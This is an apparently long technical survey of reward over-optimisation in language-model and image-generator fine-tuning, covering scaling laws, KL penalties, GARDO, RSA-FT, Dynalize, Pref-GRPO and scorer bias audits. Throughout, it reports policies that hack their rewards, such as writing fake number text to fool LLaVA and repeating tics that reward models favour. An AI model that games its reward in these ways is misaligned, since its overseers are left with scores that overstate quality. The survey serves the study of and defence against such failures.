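A fall requires another cause, which Gao and colleagues think is mostly outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may learn to reward length itself. The policy then keeps writing longer answers well past the point where length helps. This kind of failure accounts for most of β.

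Retraining the proxy on new outputs should help with the second failure but not with the first. Gao and colleagues worked out how much. If the developer divides the same total distance into k equal stages and trains a new reward model for each, the formula becomes

R(d) = d × (α − β × log d + β × log k)

In the example, a policy that moves 7.4 away from its start with one fixed proxy ends with no gain. With a single retraining halfway (k = 2), it would gain 2.56. This is the best quantitative argument for keeping the second stage and repeating it, but it is only a calculation. It assumes that α and β stay the same after every retraining and that the distances add up, and Gao and colleagues did not test either assumption. They also note that the benefit must run out at some value of k, because the formula would otherwise give unlimited reward.

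### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their simplified model, the true rewards of all possible responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a prompt makes a random share p of these responses relevant. They prove that a policy can't gain more than

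σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the KL divergence that the developer allows and M is the number of comparisons. Up to a point, a larger K permits a larger gain. Beyond K = log(1 + 2pM), the comparisons hold no more information to exploit, and further movement only risks over-optimisation.

Collecting more data helps only a little because the useful divergence grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. With p = 0.001 and 100,000 comparisons, the useful divergence ends at about 5.3. Doubling the number of comparisons raises that limit to 6.0 and increases the maximum gain by 6%. In an experiment, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from up to 300,000 comparisons provided by a reward model with 70 billion parameters. The dependence predicted by the rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

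The limit depends on M and p only through their product. Suppose a developer borrows a predictor trained on 800,000 public comparisons, and these are a tenth as relevant to the developer's prompts as purpose-made data would be. The predictor then has the same limit as one trained on 80,000 purpose-made comparisons, which is more than most projects could afford. But the proof assumes that the choice of which pairs to label doesn't depend on the rewards. Weekly labelling of the latest policy's outputs breaks this assumption, so we can infer little from the limit about how well repeated retraining works. The limit still suggests that buying more labels of the old kind is a poor way to keep a reward model reliable for longer.

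Aouad and colleagues derived the limit for any method that learns from the comparisons, with or without a reward model. Consistent with this, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that DPO and related methods, which skip the reward model, also over-optimise. It used GPT-4's verdicts as a proxy for the true reward. Gao and colleagues' formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length did not reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

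### Over-optimisation in image generators

Two of DDPO's long runs ended badly, for different reasons. In one, which rewarded pictures that compress poorly, the policy first added sharp edges and fine noise, and eventually produced nothing but noise. The scores were accurate, because noise does make a large file and a file-size counter works as well on noise as on a photograph. But the reward left out something people want, a recognisable animal, and no retraining on fresh outputs could have added it.

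The second failure was in the scorer. Black and colleagues also used the LLaVA reward with prompts that asked for a specific number of animals, and the policy learned to add text resembling that number to the image. One result shows eight turtles below the words "sixx ttutttas", which LLaVA evidently scored as six turtles. Researchers call this a typographic attack. LLaVA was never trained on the policy's early outputs, so it couldn't go stale in the sense Lee and colleagues meant, but the policy still exploited a weakness in it.

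ImageReward, an actual preference predictor, stayed reasonably reliable in the same project. Black and colleagues consider the late drop in the aesthetic score for the four wolves neither severe nor unreasonably fast, and the policy still made good pictures after 20,000 reward scores. They knew of no general method for preventing over-optimisation, so they chose their stopping points by hand.

Building the scorer from the policy's own model family doesn't solve the problem either. Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium against DiNa-LRM, a scorer they had built from the same generator. Over 150 steps, DiNa-LRM's score and PickScore, which wasn't used in training, both rose. Stray objects and drifting styles appeared only in longer runs. Liu and colleagues suspect that a scorer that works on compressed images may miss flaws in the pixels, which optimisation then amplifies.

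### The KL penalty

A KL penalty is the traditional remedy, and early evidence from image generators supported it. *DPOK* found that the penalty prevented over-saturated colours, and *PRDP* reported in 2024 that it reduced over-optimisation.

Later work is less encouraging. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) found that the penalty mainly delays reward hacking. It slowed the rise in reward, but once runs with and without it had reached about the same score, their pictures had similar faults. When trained on preference predictors, the policy kept using the same styles, colours and layouts. When trained on GenEval, it left out backgrounds and repeated whatever structures the test rewarded.

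This comparison was made by eye, but Gao and colleagues had measured the same thing in language models. In their runs, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, regardless of the penalty's strength. The penalty made the policy stop sooner on the same path, so they describe it as equivalent to early stopping. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

The findings can be reconciled. After the same number of steps, a policy trained with a penalty has usually moved less far than one trained without, so it looks better. Testing whether the penalty improves the path the policy takes requires comparing the two at the same predictor score, and those comparisons suggest it doesn't.

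### Penalising only suspicious pictures

An ordinary KL penalty also holds back pictures that deserve their high scores. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, apply it only to pictures whose scores look suspicious. They let two other predictors, ImageReward and LAION's aesthetic predictor, score each batch, and compute for every picture

suspicion = share of the batch it beats on the trained reward − average share it beats on the other two

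If a picture scores higher than 95% of the batch on the trained reward but only 40% and 50% on the two other rewards, which average 45%, its suspicion score is 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.50. The penalty applies to roughly the tenth of pictures with the highest suspicion scores.

GARDO also replaces the reference model with a copy of the current policy whenever the two drift too far apart, so the penalty doesn't keep the policy close to its starting point forever. It gives extra weight to good pictures that differ from the others for the same prompt. Like LOOP, it doesn't divide advantages by the standard deviation of the scores.

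He and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval for 2,000 steps. The other columns were not training targets.

| Training | GenEval (target) | PickScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| No KL penalty | 0.95 | 21.92 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| KL penalty on every picture | 0.81 | 22.50 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

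The ordinary penalty preserved HPSv3 and PickScore, but its GenEval score was 14 points lower than the unpenalised run's. The table doesn't rule out that an unpenalised run stopped at a GenEval score of 0.81 could have looked just as good. GARDO's result is more informative because it reached the same 0.95 as the unpenalised run and kept far more of the HPSv3 score. Leaving out the standard deviation explains little of this, since doing so in the unpenalised run only raised HPSv3 from 6.73 to 6.91.

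GARDO slows the damage a great deal but does not stop it. It still ended below the untrained model on HPSv3. In a second experiment, which rewarded correctly written text, text accuracy rose from 0.92 after 600 steps to 0.96 after 1,400, while HPSv3 fell from 9.75 to 9.51 and GenEval from 0.65 to 0.60.

The ordinary KL penalty can also keep a policy from learning something new. He and colleagues trained the model to draw one to nine objects and then asked it for ten. It drew ten 1% of the time before this training, 9% after training with a strong KL penalty, 28% without a penalty, and 38% with GARDO.

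Both main experiments trained against rule-based rewards, so they don't show how well the method protects a preference predictor such as PickScore. The method is still convenient for anyone using an existing predictor, because the suspicion check needs only two more downloads and no labels.

### Flattening the reward

Methods such as ReFL and DRaFT, which follow the predictor's gradient, allow another remedy. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, compare reward hacking to an adversarial attack, where a tiny change to the pixels reverses a classifier's verdict although the picture looks the same. They suspect that a predictor is least trustworthy where its score is sharp, meaning that it would drop a lot after a small change to the picture:

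sharpness = r(x) − the lowest r(x + ε) for any change ε smaller than ρ

The program doesn't have to search for the worst change. It estimates it with one step of length ρ against the gradient.

RSA-FT keeps the predictor fixed and trains the policy, an image generator, on a deliberately lowered score. At each step, it slightly shifts both the finished picture and the policy's weights in the directions that reduce the score fastest. It calculates the update from these shifted versions and applies it to the original weights, so the policy is rewarded only for improvements that survive small disturbances.

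To test this idea, Kim and Sim trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 and tracked the sharpness of the reward. Sharpness correlated at −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward, neither of which was a training target. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because anything that rises steadily during a run that ends in hacking will correlate with falling quality. Their direct comparison is more convincing. When they trained with DRaFT-LV on HPSv2.1, the usual gradient raised the HPSv2.1 score and lowered the others, while the flattened reward improved all of them.

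RSA-FT needs a predictor with usable gradients, so it can't protect a policy that learns from an object counter or a remote judge. It also can't correct a broad bias. If a predictor gives anime pictures high scores in general, small changes to one of them won't lower its score much.

### Combining rewards

The most common remedy in image work is to add a second reward that falls when the policy exploits the first. Xue and colleagues restored FLUX's prompt-following by adding CLIP to HPSv2.1. Liang and colleagues found that adding HPSv2.1 to GenEval brought back the missing backgrounds and made the scenes more natural.

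Training on several rewards together slows progress on each one. When Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium was trained on GenEval, HPSv2.1 and CLIP together, it achieved 93% of the GenEval gain it had made when trained on GenEval alone. The corresponding figures were 73% for HPSv2.1 and 66% for CLIP. GARDO also reports that a policy learned to write text more slowly when ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor made up a fifth of its reward, so its method uses these predictors only to find suspicious pictures.

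A combined reward is still fixed. Liang and colleagues report that it makes reward hacking milder and delays it, but that shortcuts can still dominate if training goes on long enough. They still recommend early stopping.

### Penalties that change during training

None of these remedies gives the scorer new information about what the policy is doing wrong. In October 2026, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, described a method for language models that does. Their system, Dynalize, leaves the reward model's weights fixed and subtracts penalties from its score:

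reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties that the response triggers

The list of penalties starts empty. Every five training steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 recent responses with their scores and looks for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to encourage. If it finds a new habit in the responses to at least two prompts, it adds a description of the habit to the list. A smaller model checks every later response against the whole list. For example, a response with a score of 1.2 that shows two listed habits receives 0.2 instead. The program removes a penalty once none of the sampled responses triggers it.

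Baldo and colleagues tested two tasks, with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as the policy. In counselling, the policy wrote replies to patients, and a reward model trained on clinical psychologists' annotations scored them. In creative writing, it wrote short stories, scored by an existing reward model from LitBench, a public collection of human preferences between stories. Training lasted 200 steps. They estimated true quality with separate benchmarks, MindEval for counselling and EQ-Bench for stories.

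| Training | Counselling, best | Counselling, final | Stories, best | Stories, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

When the policy was trained against the reward model alone, the reward model's score rose throughout, while the benchmark scores rose and then fell, as Gao and colleagues' law predicts. The policy also picked up habits that were often harmless in a single response but absurd when repeated across many. By the end, about 60% of counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The habits also spread to the policy's private reasoning, which the reward model never scored. Dynalize found 20 habits in counselling, including asking questions with several parts. By the end of training, the average reply contained more than four of these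 habits without penalties and fewer than two with Dynalize.

GLM 5.2 both proposed the penalties and judged the counselling benchmark, which could have favoured Dynalize. But when Kimi-K3 judged instead, the final scores were 3.54 without penalties and 4.06 with them, so the advantage doesn't depend on using GLM 5.2 as the judge.

The table also shows that stopping the plain run at its best point would have avoided the whole decline, from 3.69 to 3.37 in counselling and from 58.9 to 54.8 in writing. Dynalize's best result was better still, but by less than the plain run lost from training too long. Early stopping requires a measure of quality that the policy isn't training on. A second predictor is the easiest option, but it can fail if it shares the first one's biases, as PickScore did when FLUX was trained against HPSv2.1. Asking people to compare a few saved versions of the policy is safer,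 and takes far fewer judgements than training a reward model.

### When retraining didn't help

Baldo and colleagues then tried the natural repair for a developer who has their own reward model, which is to train a new one on additional data. They had a list of the habits that the counselling policy had exploited and thousands of responses that showed them. For each prompt, they took a response that triggered no penalty and scored in the top quarter on the original reward model, and paired it with one that triggered at least one penalty. This gave about 15,000 new pairs, which they added to the original 30,000 or so.

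Training against the new model produced the same curve, with the benchmark score rising and then falling while the reward kept climbing. Most of the habits Dynalize found this time differed from the earlier ones, so retraining had changed which mistakes the policy exploited without making the reward model robust. The reward model's accuracy on test pairs barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%, and a developer could not have predicted the problem from this accuracy in either version.

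This weakens the case for keeping the second stage. The counselling reward model was trained as advocates of that stage recommend, on experts' preferences for the task itself, yet it failed in the same way as the borrowed model for stories. A reward model that is trained once and then frozen is also a fixed predictor, so it needs the same safeguards as a downloaded one.

However, the experiment covered only one round of retraining on one task, so it doesn't refute repeated retraining. No person compared the new pairs, and the original reward model helped choose the preferred responses, so some of its biases probably carried over. Anthropic's weekly retraining used fresh human judgements and seemed to help. The calculation by Gao and colleagues also assumes that the policy continues from where it was when the reward model is replaced.

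For reliability, the advantage of training a reward model over borrowing a predictor is that the developer can keep collecting human comparisons and retraining the model as the policy changes. A developer who plans a long run and can pay for those labels therefore has a good reason to train one. In a short run that ends at the first signs of decline, a reward model trained only once offers little extra protection against over-optimisation, though it may still suit the task better from the start.

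## Does the predictor suit the task and the policy?

Early stopping and retraining address errors that grow as the policy changes, but a predictor can also be unsuitable before the first update. It may lack information that the task depends on, reflect the preferences of people other than the intended users, or give almost the same score to everything the policy produces. A developer can check for these problems before starting a training run.

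### A score that ignores the prompt

LAION's aesthetic predictor, which Black and colleagues used in their DDPO experiments, takes only the picture as input, so it gives a picture the same score whatever the user asked for.

The formula for the ideal policy shows how much this can matter. Suppose the reference model, asked for a horse in a meadow, draws the horse 90% of the time and an empty meadow 10% of the time. If the predictor scores the horse pictures 5.5 and the empty meadows 6.5, then with β = 0.5 the ideal policy leaves out the horse 45% of the time. Without a KL penalty, the ideal policy would answer every prompt with the same highest-scoring picture, though real runs stop long before that point.

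Tanishq Abraham, who posts as iScienceLuvr (2023), replicated DDPO with this predictor. The reward rose during training, but one reader noticed that the trained model had mostly stopped drawing legs, and another thought its pictures looked a lot like LAION's dataset. The legs may be missing only because the policy had switched to closer framing, which is fine for a portrait. But the predictor would have rewarded the same change if the prompt had asked for a running horse.

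Adding a scorer that receives the prompt, as Xue and colleagues did with CLIP, helps with this problem, but such a scorer can still give the prompt too little weight. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, had a language model rewrite 300 ordinary captions to ask for things people usually dislike, such as smudged shapes or bad lighting. They then gave the scorer the rewritten prompt with two pictures, one that followed it and one made from the original caption. In one example, the prompt asked for a noisy, badly lit picture, and HPSv3 gave 0.17 to the picture that matched and 11.56 to the polished one that didn't. In two other examples, the picture that didn't match again scored higher, but by a smaller margin (14.56 against 11.89, and 10.43 against 6.50).

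Guo and colleagues also note that Munch's *The Scream* scores only 5.23 on HPSv3, while polished AI pictures often score 10 to 15. This is weaker evidence, because training on pairs of pictures for the same prompt doesn't make scores for different prompts comparable. A bias against ugly pictures matters little to a stock-photo service, whose customers rarely want them, but it could ruin a tool for horror-game designers.

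### Whose taste the scorers learned

*The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) investigated whose ratings went into a widely used version of LAION's predictor. About 60% of the training images came from an English-language photography competition site. Most of the rest came from a Discord bot for AI art, where the 50 most active volunteers supplied 87.4% of the ratings. LAION's founder built the predictor alone and chose its design and data mix largely by personal taste.

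Taylor and colleagues then ran the predictor on existing art. Of 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art, only 177 scored 6.5 or more, a common threshold for high quality. None of these came from the Egyptian or Islamic departments, or from the department for Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania. Some of this is probably due to the medium rather than the culture, since no Greek or Roman work reached 6.5 either and photographs of solid objects tend to score low. That explanation fits the results for paintings less well. The predictor gave at least 6.5 to 168 of 170 works by Antoine Blanchard, who painted realistic city scenes, but to only one of 762 Picassos and none of 4,968 abstract paintings.

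Such an audit doesn't fully predict what a policy will do. Realistic paintings scored highest in this one, but Black and colleagues' policy moved from realistic animals to artistic drawings. The pictures a policy can generate differ from the existing art that was audited.

In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) directly tested the effects of optimising for a scorer by adjusting the starting noise of each picture to raise its score, leaving the weights of three fast generators unchanged. With PickScore, the share of pictures that a classifier flagged as not safe for work rose by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. In another test, the starting pictures showed people of different races, and the prompts didn't mention race. After optimisation with ImageReward or HPS, a classifier labelled more than 80% of the pictures that had originally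 shown Black people as White.

Adjusting the noise differs from training the policy, so these effects may be larger or smaller in training. Their direction fits what Zhang and colleagues saw at Pinterest, where training on ImageReward made skin tones less varied.

Audits can also mislead. In *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, Xu (2026) lightened or darkened only the skin in each picture. On 54 generated faces, LAION's predictor gave higher scores to darker skin. On 210 photographs of real people, the effect was reversed and less than a sixth as large, and both lightening and darkening usually lowered the score. Xu concludes that testing only generated faces misrepresents a scorer's bias. But a policy's pictures are all generated, so the result on generated faces may be more relevant to reinforcement learning. Xu also stresses that skin lightness is only one part of how people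 perceive race, so the study doesn't contradict Abdel Magid and colleagues.

More careful labelling doesn't necessarily make a scorer more representative. According to Guo and colleagues, almost 89% of HPSv3's annotators were between 18 and 40, and its developers trained only on pairs for which confidence in the annotators' agreement exceeded 95%. This filtering makes the labels less noisy, but it removes the pairs on which tastes differ.

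### Learning each user's taste

Personalised preference tuning gives up on a single taste for everyone. Dang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Preference Fine-tuning of Diffusion Models*, trained one generator on the choices of thousands of Pick-a-Pic users and told it, in effect, who had made each choice. Their method, PPD, works as follows:

1. For each user, the program takes four comparisons, each with its prompt, the preferred picture and the rejected one.
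2. A vision-language model processes them, and the program keeps some of its internal activations as a list of numbers that represents the user.
3. New layers in the generator, Stable Cascade, take this list as an extra input alongside the prompt.
4. Training applies the Diffusion-DPO loss to the same user's comparisons and changes only the new layers.

A new user needs to supply only four comparisons, and no further training is needed. The lists seem to capture something personal. When a classifier was used to identify which of 300 users a list came from, its top 16 guesses included the right user 90% of the time, compared with about 5% by chance.

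To evaluate PPD, Dang and colleagues showed GPT-4o four of a user's comparisons and asked which of two new pictures that user would prefer. It chose PPD's picture over the original Stable Cascade's 83% of the time for users from the training data and 78% for new ones, although the paper's abstract gives an average of 76%. GPT-4o is a reasonable stand-in for real users, since it matched their choices 83% of the time in a separate check. The baseline is a bigger weakness. The original Stable Cascade had not gone through this preference training, so some of the gain may come from pictures that nearly everyone likes better. A comparison with ordinary Diffusion-DPO would separate that general improvement from the effect of personalization, but for real users the paper makes this comparison only through example pictures.

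A test with three artificial users gives some idea of how much is lost by sharing one model. One user always chose the picture with the higher CLIP score, another followed LAION's predictor, and the third followed HPSv2. PPD's shared model achieved between 54% and 77% of the gain from separate models tuned for each scorer.

Later methods represent users more simply. *PIPE* treats each user as a weighted mix of a few base types and reports a 63.2% win rate against PPD. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) is closer to how predictors are usually used. It fits a personal reward to each user's comparisons and uses it to steer a generator with fixed weights. All three methods still need some comparisons from every user, and a downloaded predictor can't supply them.

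### When the scores barely differ

Even a predictor that ranks outputs exactly as the users would can make training very slow. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, trace this to the reward variance, which measures how far apart the scores of the policy's own outputs are. For a prompt x it equals

½ × the average of (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²

over pairs of outputs y and y′ that the policy writes for that prompt. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. If one scorer gives three outputs 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 and another gives them 0.501, 0.500 and 0.499, both are equally accurate, but the second has a variance 160,000 times smaller.

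When the scores are nearly equal, the pushes towards some outputs and away from others nearly cancel, and the policy hardly moves. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the true reward by a fixed amount is at least of the order of

(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times longer. Multiplying every score by a constant also changes the variance, so the researchers put all scorers on a common scale before comparing them.

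In their main experiment, they used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward and Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, as the policy. They trained several reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own outputs and responses from a public dataset. They also made an artificial scorer by shrinking the gaps between the true rewards without changing their order.

| Scorer | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on the public dataset |
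|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on the public dataset | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed scorer made no mistakes, yet the true reward rose much more slowly with it than with less accurate scorers. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, a trained reward model even worked better than the true reward, but it loses that advantage in a long run because the policy starts to exploit its errors. After one pass, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with variance, at 0.94 with a measure that combined variance and accuracy, and at −0.28 with accuracy alone, measured on the policy's outputs. These correlations come from only a few scorers, one of them built to be slow, so the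 exact numbers don't mean much.

Training a reward model on the policy's own outputs doubled the variance and raised accuracy on those outputs by seven points compared with training on the public dataset alone. This is some of the best evidence for training on the policy's own outputs. A developer who chose between the two reward models by their accuracy on the public dataset would have picked the worse one.

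Razin and colleagues also used four public reward models to train several language models, and the best reward model depended on the policy. One of the four produced the highest reward variance with every policy, and the scores it assigned rose the most during training. Because it was inaccurate, true reward did not rise to match.

### Pref-GRPO: win rates instead of scores

GRPO divides each group's scores by their standard deviation, so scores of 0.501, 0.500 and 0.499 become advantages of about +1.22, 0 and −1.22, the same as 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 would. This seems to solve the problem of low variance, but it also amplifies random differences and slight biases. LOOP avoids this by leaving out the division.

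Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, call this an "illusory advantage" and consider it a root cause of reward hacking. In their runs, training on HPSv2 led to oversaturated pictures, and training on UnifiedReward, another learned scorer, led to unnaturally dark ones. Their method has a judge compare the pictures in a group two at a time. The reward for each picture is its win rate,

w = comparisons won / (G − 1)

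where G is the number of pictures in the group.

If the judge puts three pictures in a clear order, their win rates are 1, 0.5 and 0, and normalisation again gives advantages of +1.22, 0 and −1.22. These now rest on direct comparisons, which are usually more reliable than separate scores for similar pictures. Showing the judge each pair in both orders also cancels some errors. A judge that always favours the picture shown first then gives every picture the same win rate, so the group has no effect on the policy. Random verdicts don't cancel like this, and normalisation still amplifies them.

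Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on 5,000 prompts. UniGenBench is their own test of how well pictures follow the prompt. They did not use ImageReward as a training target.

| FLUX.1-dev | UniGenBench | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 61.3 | 1.27 |
| Trained on HPSv2 | 58.8 | 1.34 |
| Trained on HPSv2 and CLIP | 61.8 | 1.30 |
| Trained on UnifiedReward | 63.6 | 1.38 |
| Pref-GRPO | 69.5 | 1.44 |

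The improvement is large, but it may not all come from the pairwise comparisons. Pref-GRPO used UnifiedReward-Think, which reasons before choosing between pictures, while the plain UnifiedReward scored pictures one at a time. Using the same judge for both would have been a cleaner test. There is also some evidence that dividing by the standard deviation is not to blame. When He and colleagues removed that step from their unpenalised GenEval run, the pictures' HPSv3 score barely recovered. But GenEval is a rule-based reward, and its scores may not cluster as tightly as a learned predictor's.

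Pref-GRPO needs far more judging. With eight pictures per prompt, comparing every pair in both orders takes 56 calls to the judge instead of eight, and with 16 pictures it takes 240. Wang and colleagues ran the judge on a separate inference server. LOOP's solution requires no extra judging, but the policy then learns slowly from any group of pictures with similar scores.

### Checks before training

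The most useful check is to compare the predictor's choices with people's on the policy's own outputs. The developer generates pairs of pictures from typical prompts, asks some of the intended users to choose between them, and counts how often the predictor's choice matches. With 200 pairs and 65% agreement, the margin of error is about seven percentage points either way, which is small enough to rule out a predictor that does no better than chance but too large to choose between two similar ones. With 500 pairs, the margin is about four points. The natural comparison is how often people agree with each other, which was only about 65% for ImageReward's annotators. Some pairs should include an attractive picture that doesn't match the prompt, since a predictor that ignores the prompt will usually get those wrong.

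Developers can measure the spread of scores without human labels. They score several pictures for each prompt, then score the same pictures again after changes nobody would notice, such as saving them in another format. If these changes move the scores about as much as the scores differ between pictures for the same prompt, the ranking is mostly noise, and GRPO will amplify that noise. The pictures must come from the policy that the developers plan to train, because the same predictor can separate one model's outputs well and another's poorly. A small spread can also mean that the pictures are too similar. If people can't choose between them either, the developers need more varied outputs.

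Before training starts, the developer should also pick a second scorer that has as little in common with the first as possible, and use it only for evaluation. For a run that trains on HPSv2, ImageReward is probably a better check than PickScore, which builds on CLIP as HPSv2 does. HPSv2 and ImageReward still overlap, since both were trained on pictures made with DiffusionDB prompts. A test based on object detection, such as GenEval, has different weaknesses and can catch a policy that makes attractive pictures of the wrong thing.

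## What does a separate scorer add to the comparisons?

A developer who has comparisons for the task can train on them directly with DPO, without a separate scorer. A scorer trained on those same comparisons can't hold any information about people's preferences that the comparisons lack. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) bases this on the data-processing inequality, a theorem which says that processing data can't add information about its source. The policy's new outputs don't add any either, because the scorer labels them, not a person. Yet Swamy and colleagues cite a series of academic and industry studies in which language models trained with a separate scorer did better.

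A borrowed predictor such as PickScore can add information because it learned from hundreds of thousands of choices that the developer doesn't have. But if a scorer trained on the same comparisons as DPO also helps, DPO must be leaving some of the information in them unused. That would be a reason to use a scorer regardless of who trained it.

### When the two routes give the same policy

Under ideal conditions, a separate scorer makes no difference. Swamy and colleagues prove that RLHF and DPO produce the same policy for any number of comparisons if the optimisation is exact, the policy can represent the solution, and the reward model covers the same set of reward functions as the policy's implicit reward.

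Real models often don't meet these conditions. InstructGPT's reward model, for instance, was far smaller than its largest policy, so the two could hardly represent the same functions. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song et al., 2025) analyzes what happens with unlimited data when one of the models is too limited to represent what it needs to learn.

| | Policy can represent the ideal policy | Policy can't |
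|---|---|---|
| Reward model can represent the true reward | Equal | RLHF at least as good |
| Reward model can't | DPO at least as good | Either can win |

When only the policy is too limited, RLHF still learns the right reward and then finds the best policy available. DPO chooses the policy that best fits the comparisons, which may not be the one that earns the most reward. When only the reward model is too limited, RLHF passes the reward model's error on to the policy, while DPO avoids it. LAION's aesthetic predictor is an extreme example of a limited reward model because it never receives the prompt.

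With limited data, the number of parameters matters too. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, analysed simple linear models with n comparisons, d_R parameters in the reward and d_P in the policy. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the true reward lost to limited data is

RLHF: √(d_R / n)

DPO: d_P / (β × n)

If the developer sets β to √(d_P / n), DPO's loss becomes √(d_P / n), and which method has the lower loss depends on whether the policy or the reward model has more parameters. A policy with four times as many parameters as the reward model would need four times as many comparisons. If no linear reward fits people's preferences, RLHF has an additional error that more data can't remove. DPO's corresponding error shrinks as β falls, but a lower β also increases d_P / (β × n), so the developer needs more comparisons to benefit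 from lowering it.

Shi and colleagues found a wider gap when the true reward depends on only k of d features. In that case, a reward model whose training favours simple solutions has an error of about k × log d / n, while DPO's error is at least of the order of d / n. With 10 relevant features out of 1,000, that is roughly 69 / n against 1,000 / n. In theory, then, a separate scorer is better if judging outputs is simpler than producing them, but the theory doesn't establish whether that is true of summaries or pictures.

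### How large the difference is

In an early comparison, *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) used Llama 2 7B and Anthropic's public helpfulness and harmlessness data. GPT-4 preferred the answer from the policy trained with a reward model and PPO in 42% of cases, preferred the DPO policy's answer in 30%, and rated the rest as ties.

They also tried iterative DPO, in which the policy writes new responses, a reward model labels them, and DPO trains on the resulting pairs. A separate reward model that took no part in training gave DPO a score of 0.611, iterative DPO 0.678, and PPO 0.718. Fresh pairs labelled by a scorer closed about 60% of the gap between DPO and PPO, with the DPO loss unchanged.

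On a safety dataset the difference was much larger. DPO gave safe answers 55.4% of the time, against 99.5% for PPO. Adding supervised training on the dataset's safe answers before DPO raised its rate to 71.8%, and four rounds of iterative DPO raised it to 99.9%, although the answers were much less helpful than PPO's. Xu and colleagues also report that PPO did far better on programming problems, but its reward came from test cases, so those results provide little evidence about learned scorers.

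PPO and DPO are different algorithms, so it is hard to isolate the scorer's contribution by comparing them. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) therefore used one loss, IPO, for both offline and online training in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. In place of people, an 11-billion-parameter model labelled the comparisons in four public datasets. The offline policy learned directly from these labels. The researchers also trained a smaller preference model on the same labels. This model compared pairs of new responses from the online policy, which learned from those comparisons.

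The online policy generally won more often than the offline one at the same KL divergence from the starting policy, and it reached a higher peak on all four datasets. The researchers varied the settings only for the offline runs, so better tuning can't explain the online advantage. Both policies eventually got worse through over-optimisation.

Swamy and colleagues ran a similar test with the DPO loss, training Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. In the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries per prompt, a reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and the worst. The online and offline versions used the same starting model, human comparisons and training settings. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online policy's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher. A round of online DPO also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO on the same comparisons, and improved it more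 than a second pass through those comparisons did.

More recent results are less uniform. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (July 2026) includes DPO and "direct reward", which presumably trains on a reward score, as baselines on Anthropic's data. Its figures are win rates against each model family's original instruction-tuned version, excluding ties.

| Starting model | DPO | Direct reward |
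|---|---|---|
| Qwen, instruction-tuned | 46.9% | 72.4% |
| Qwen, supervised tuning | 82.0% | 73.8% |
| Gemma, instruction-tuned | 47.1% | 68.4% |
| Gemma, supervised tuning | 54.2% | 75.9% |

DPO had the higher win rate in one of the four cases. The two methods were never compared directly, and 63% of the comparisons in one of the DPO runs were ties, so small differences mean little. Still, the Qwen result is a reason not to assume that using a separate scorer always gives better results.

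### Fresh outputs

A scorer can label the policy's current outputs, which is the most obvious difference between the routes. To test whether those outputs were simply better training data, Tang and colleagues saved every labelled pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs, and trained a new policy on them offline. The new policy mostly did little better than one trained on the original comparisons. It came close to the online policy only on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots.

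Training on the same pairs in their original order reproduces the online run exactly, so the order must matter, though a little shuffling did no harm. The policy seems to learn most from a pair while it is still likely to write those responses. Pairs written by the final, much stronger policy hardly helped, even though its responses were better, and pairs with at least one response from the starting policy worked better. The gap between online and offline training narrowed only slowly as the policy grew from 770 million to 11 billion parameters.

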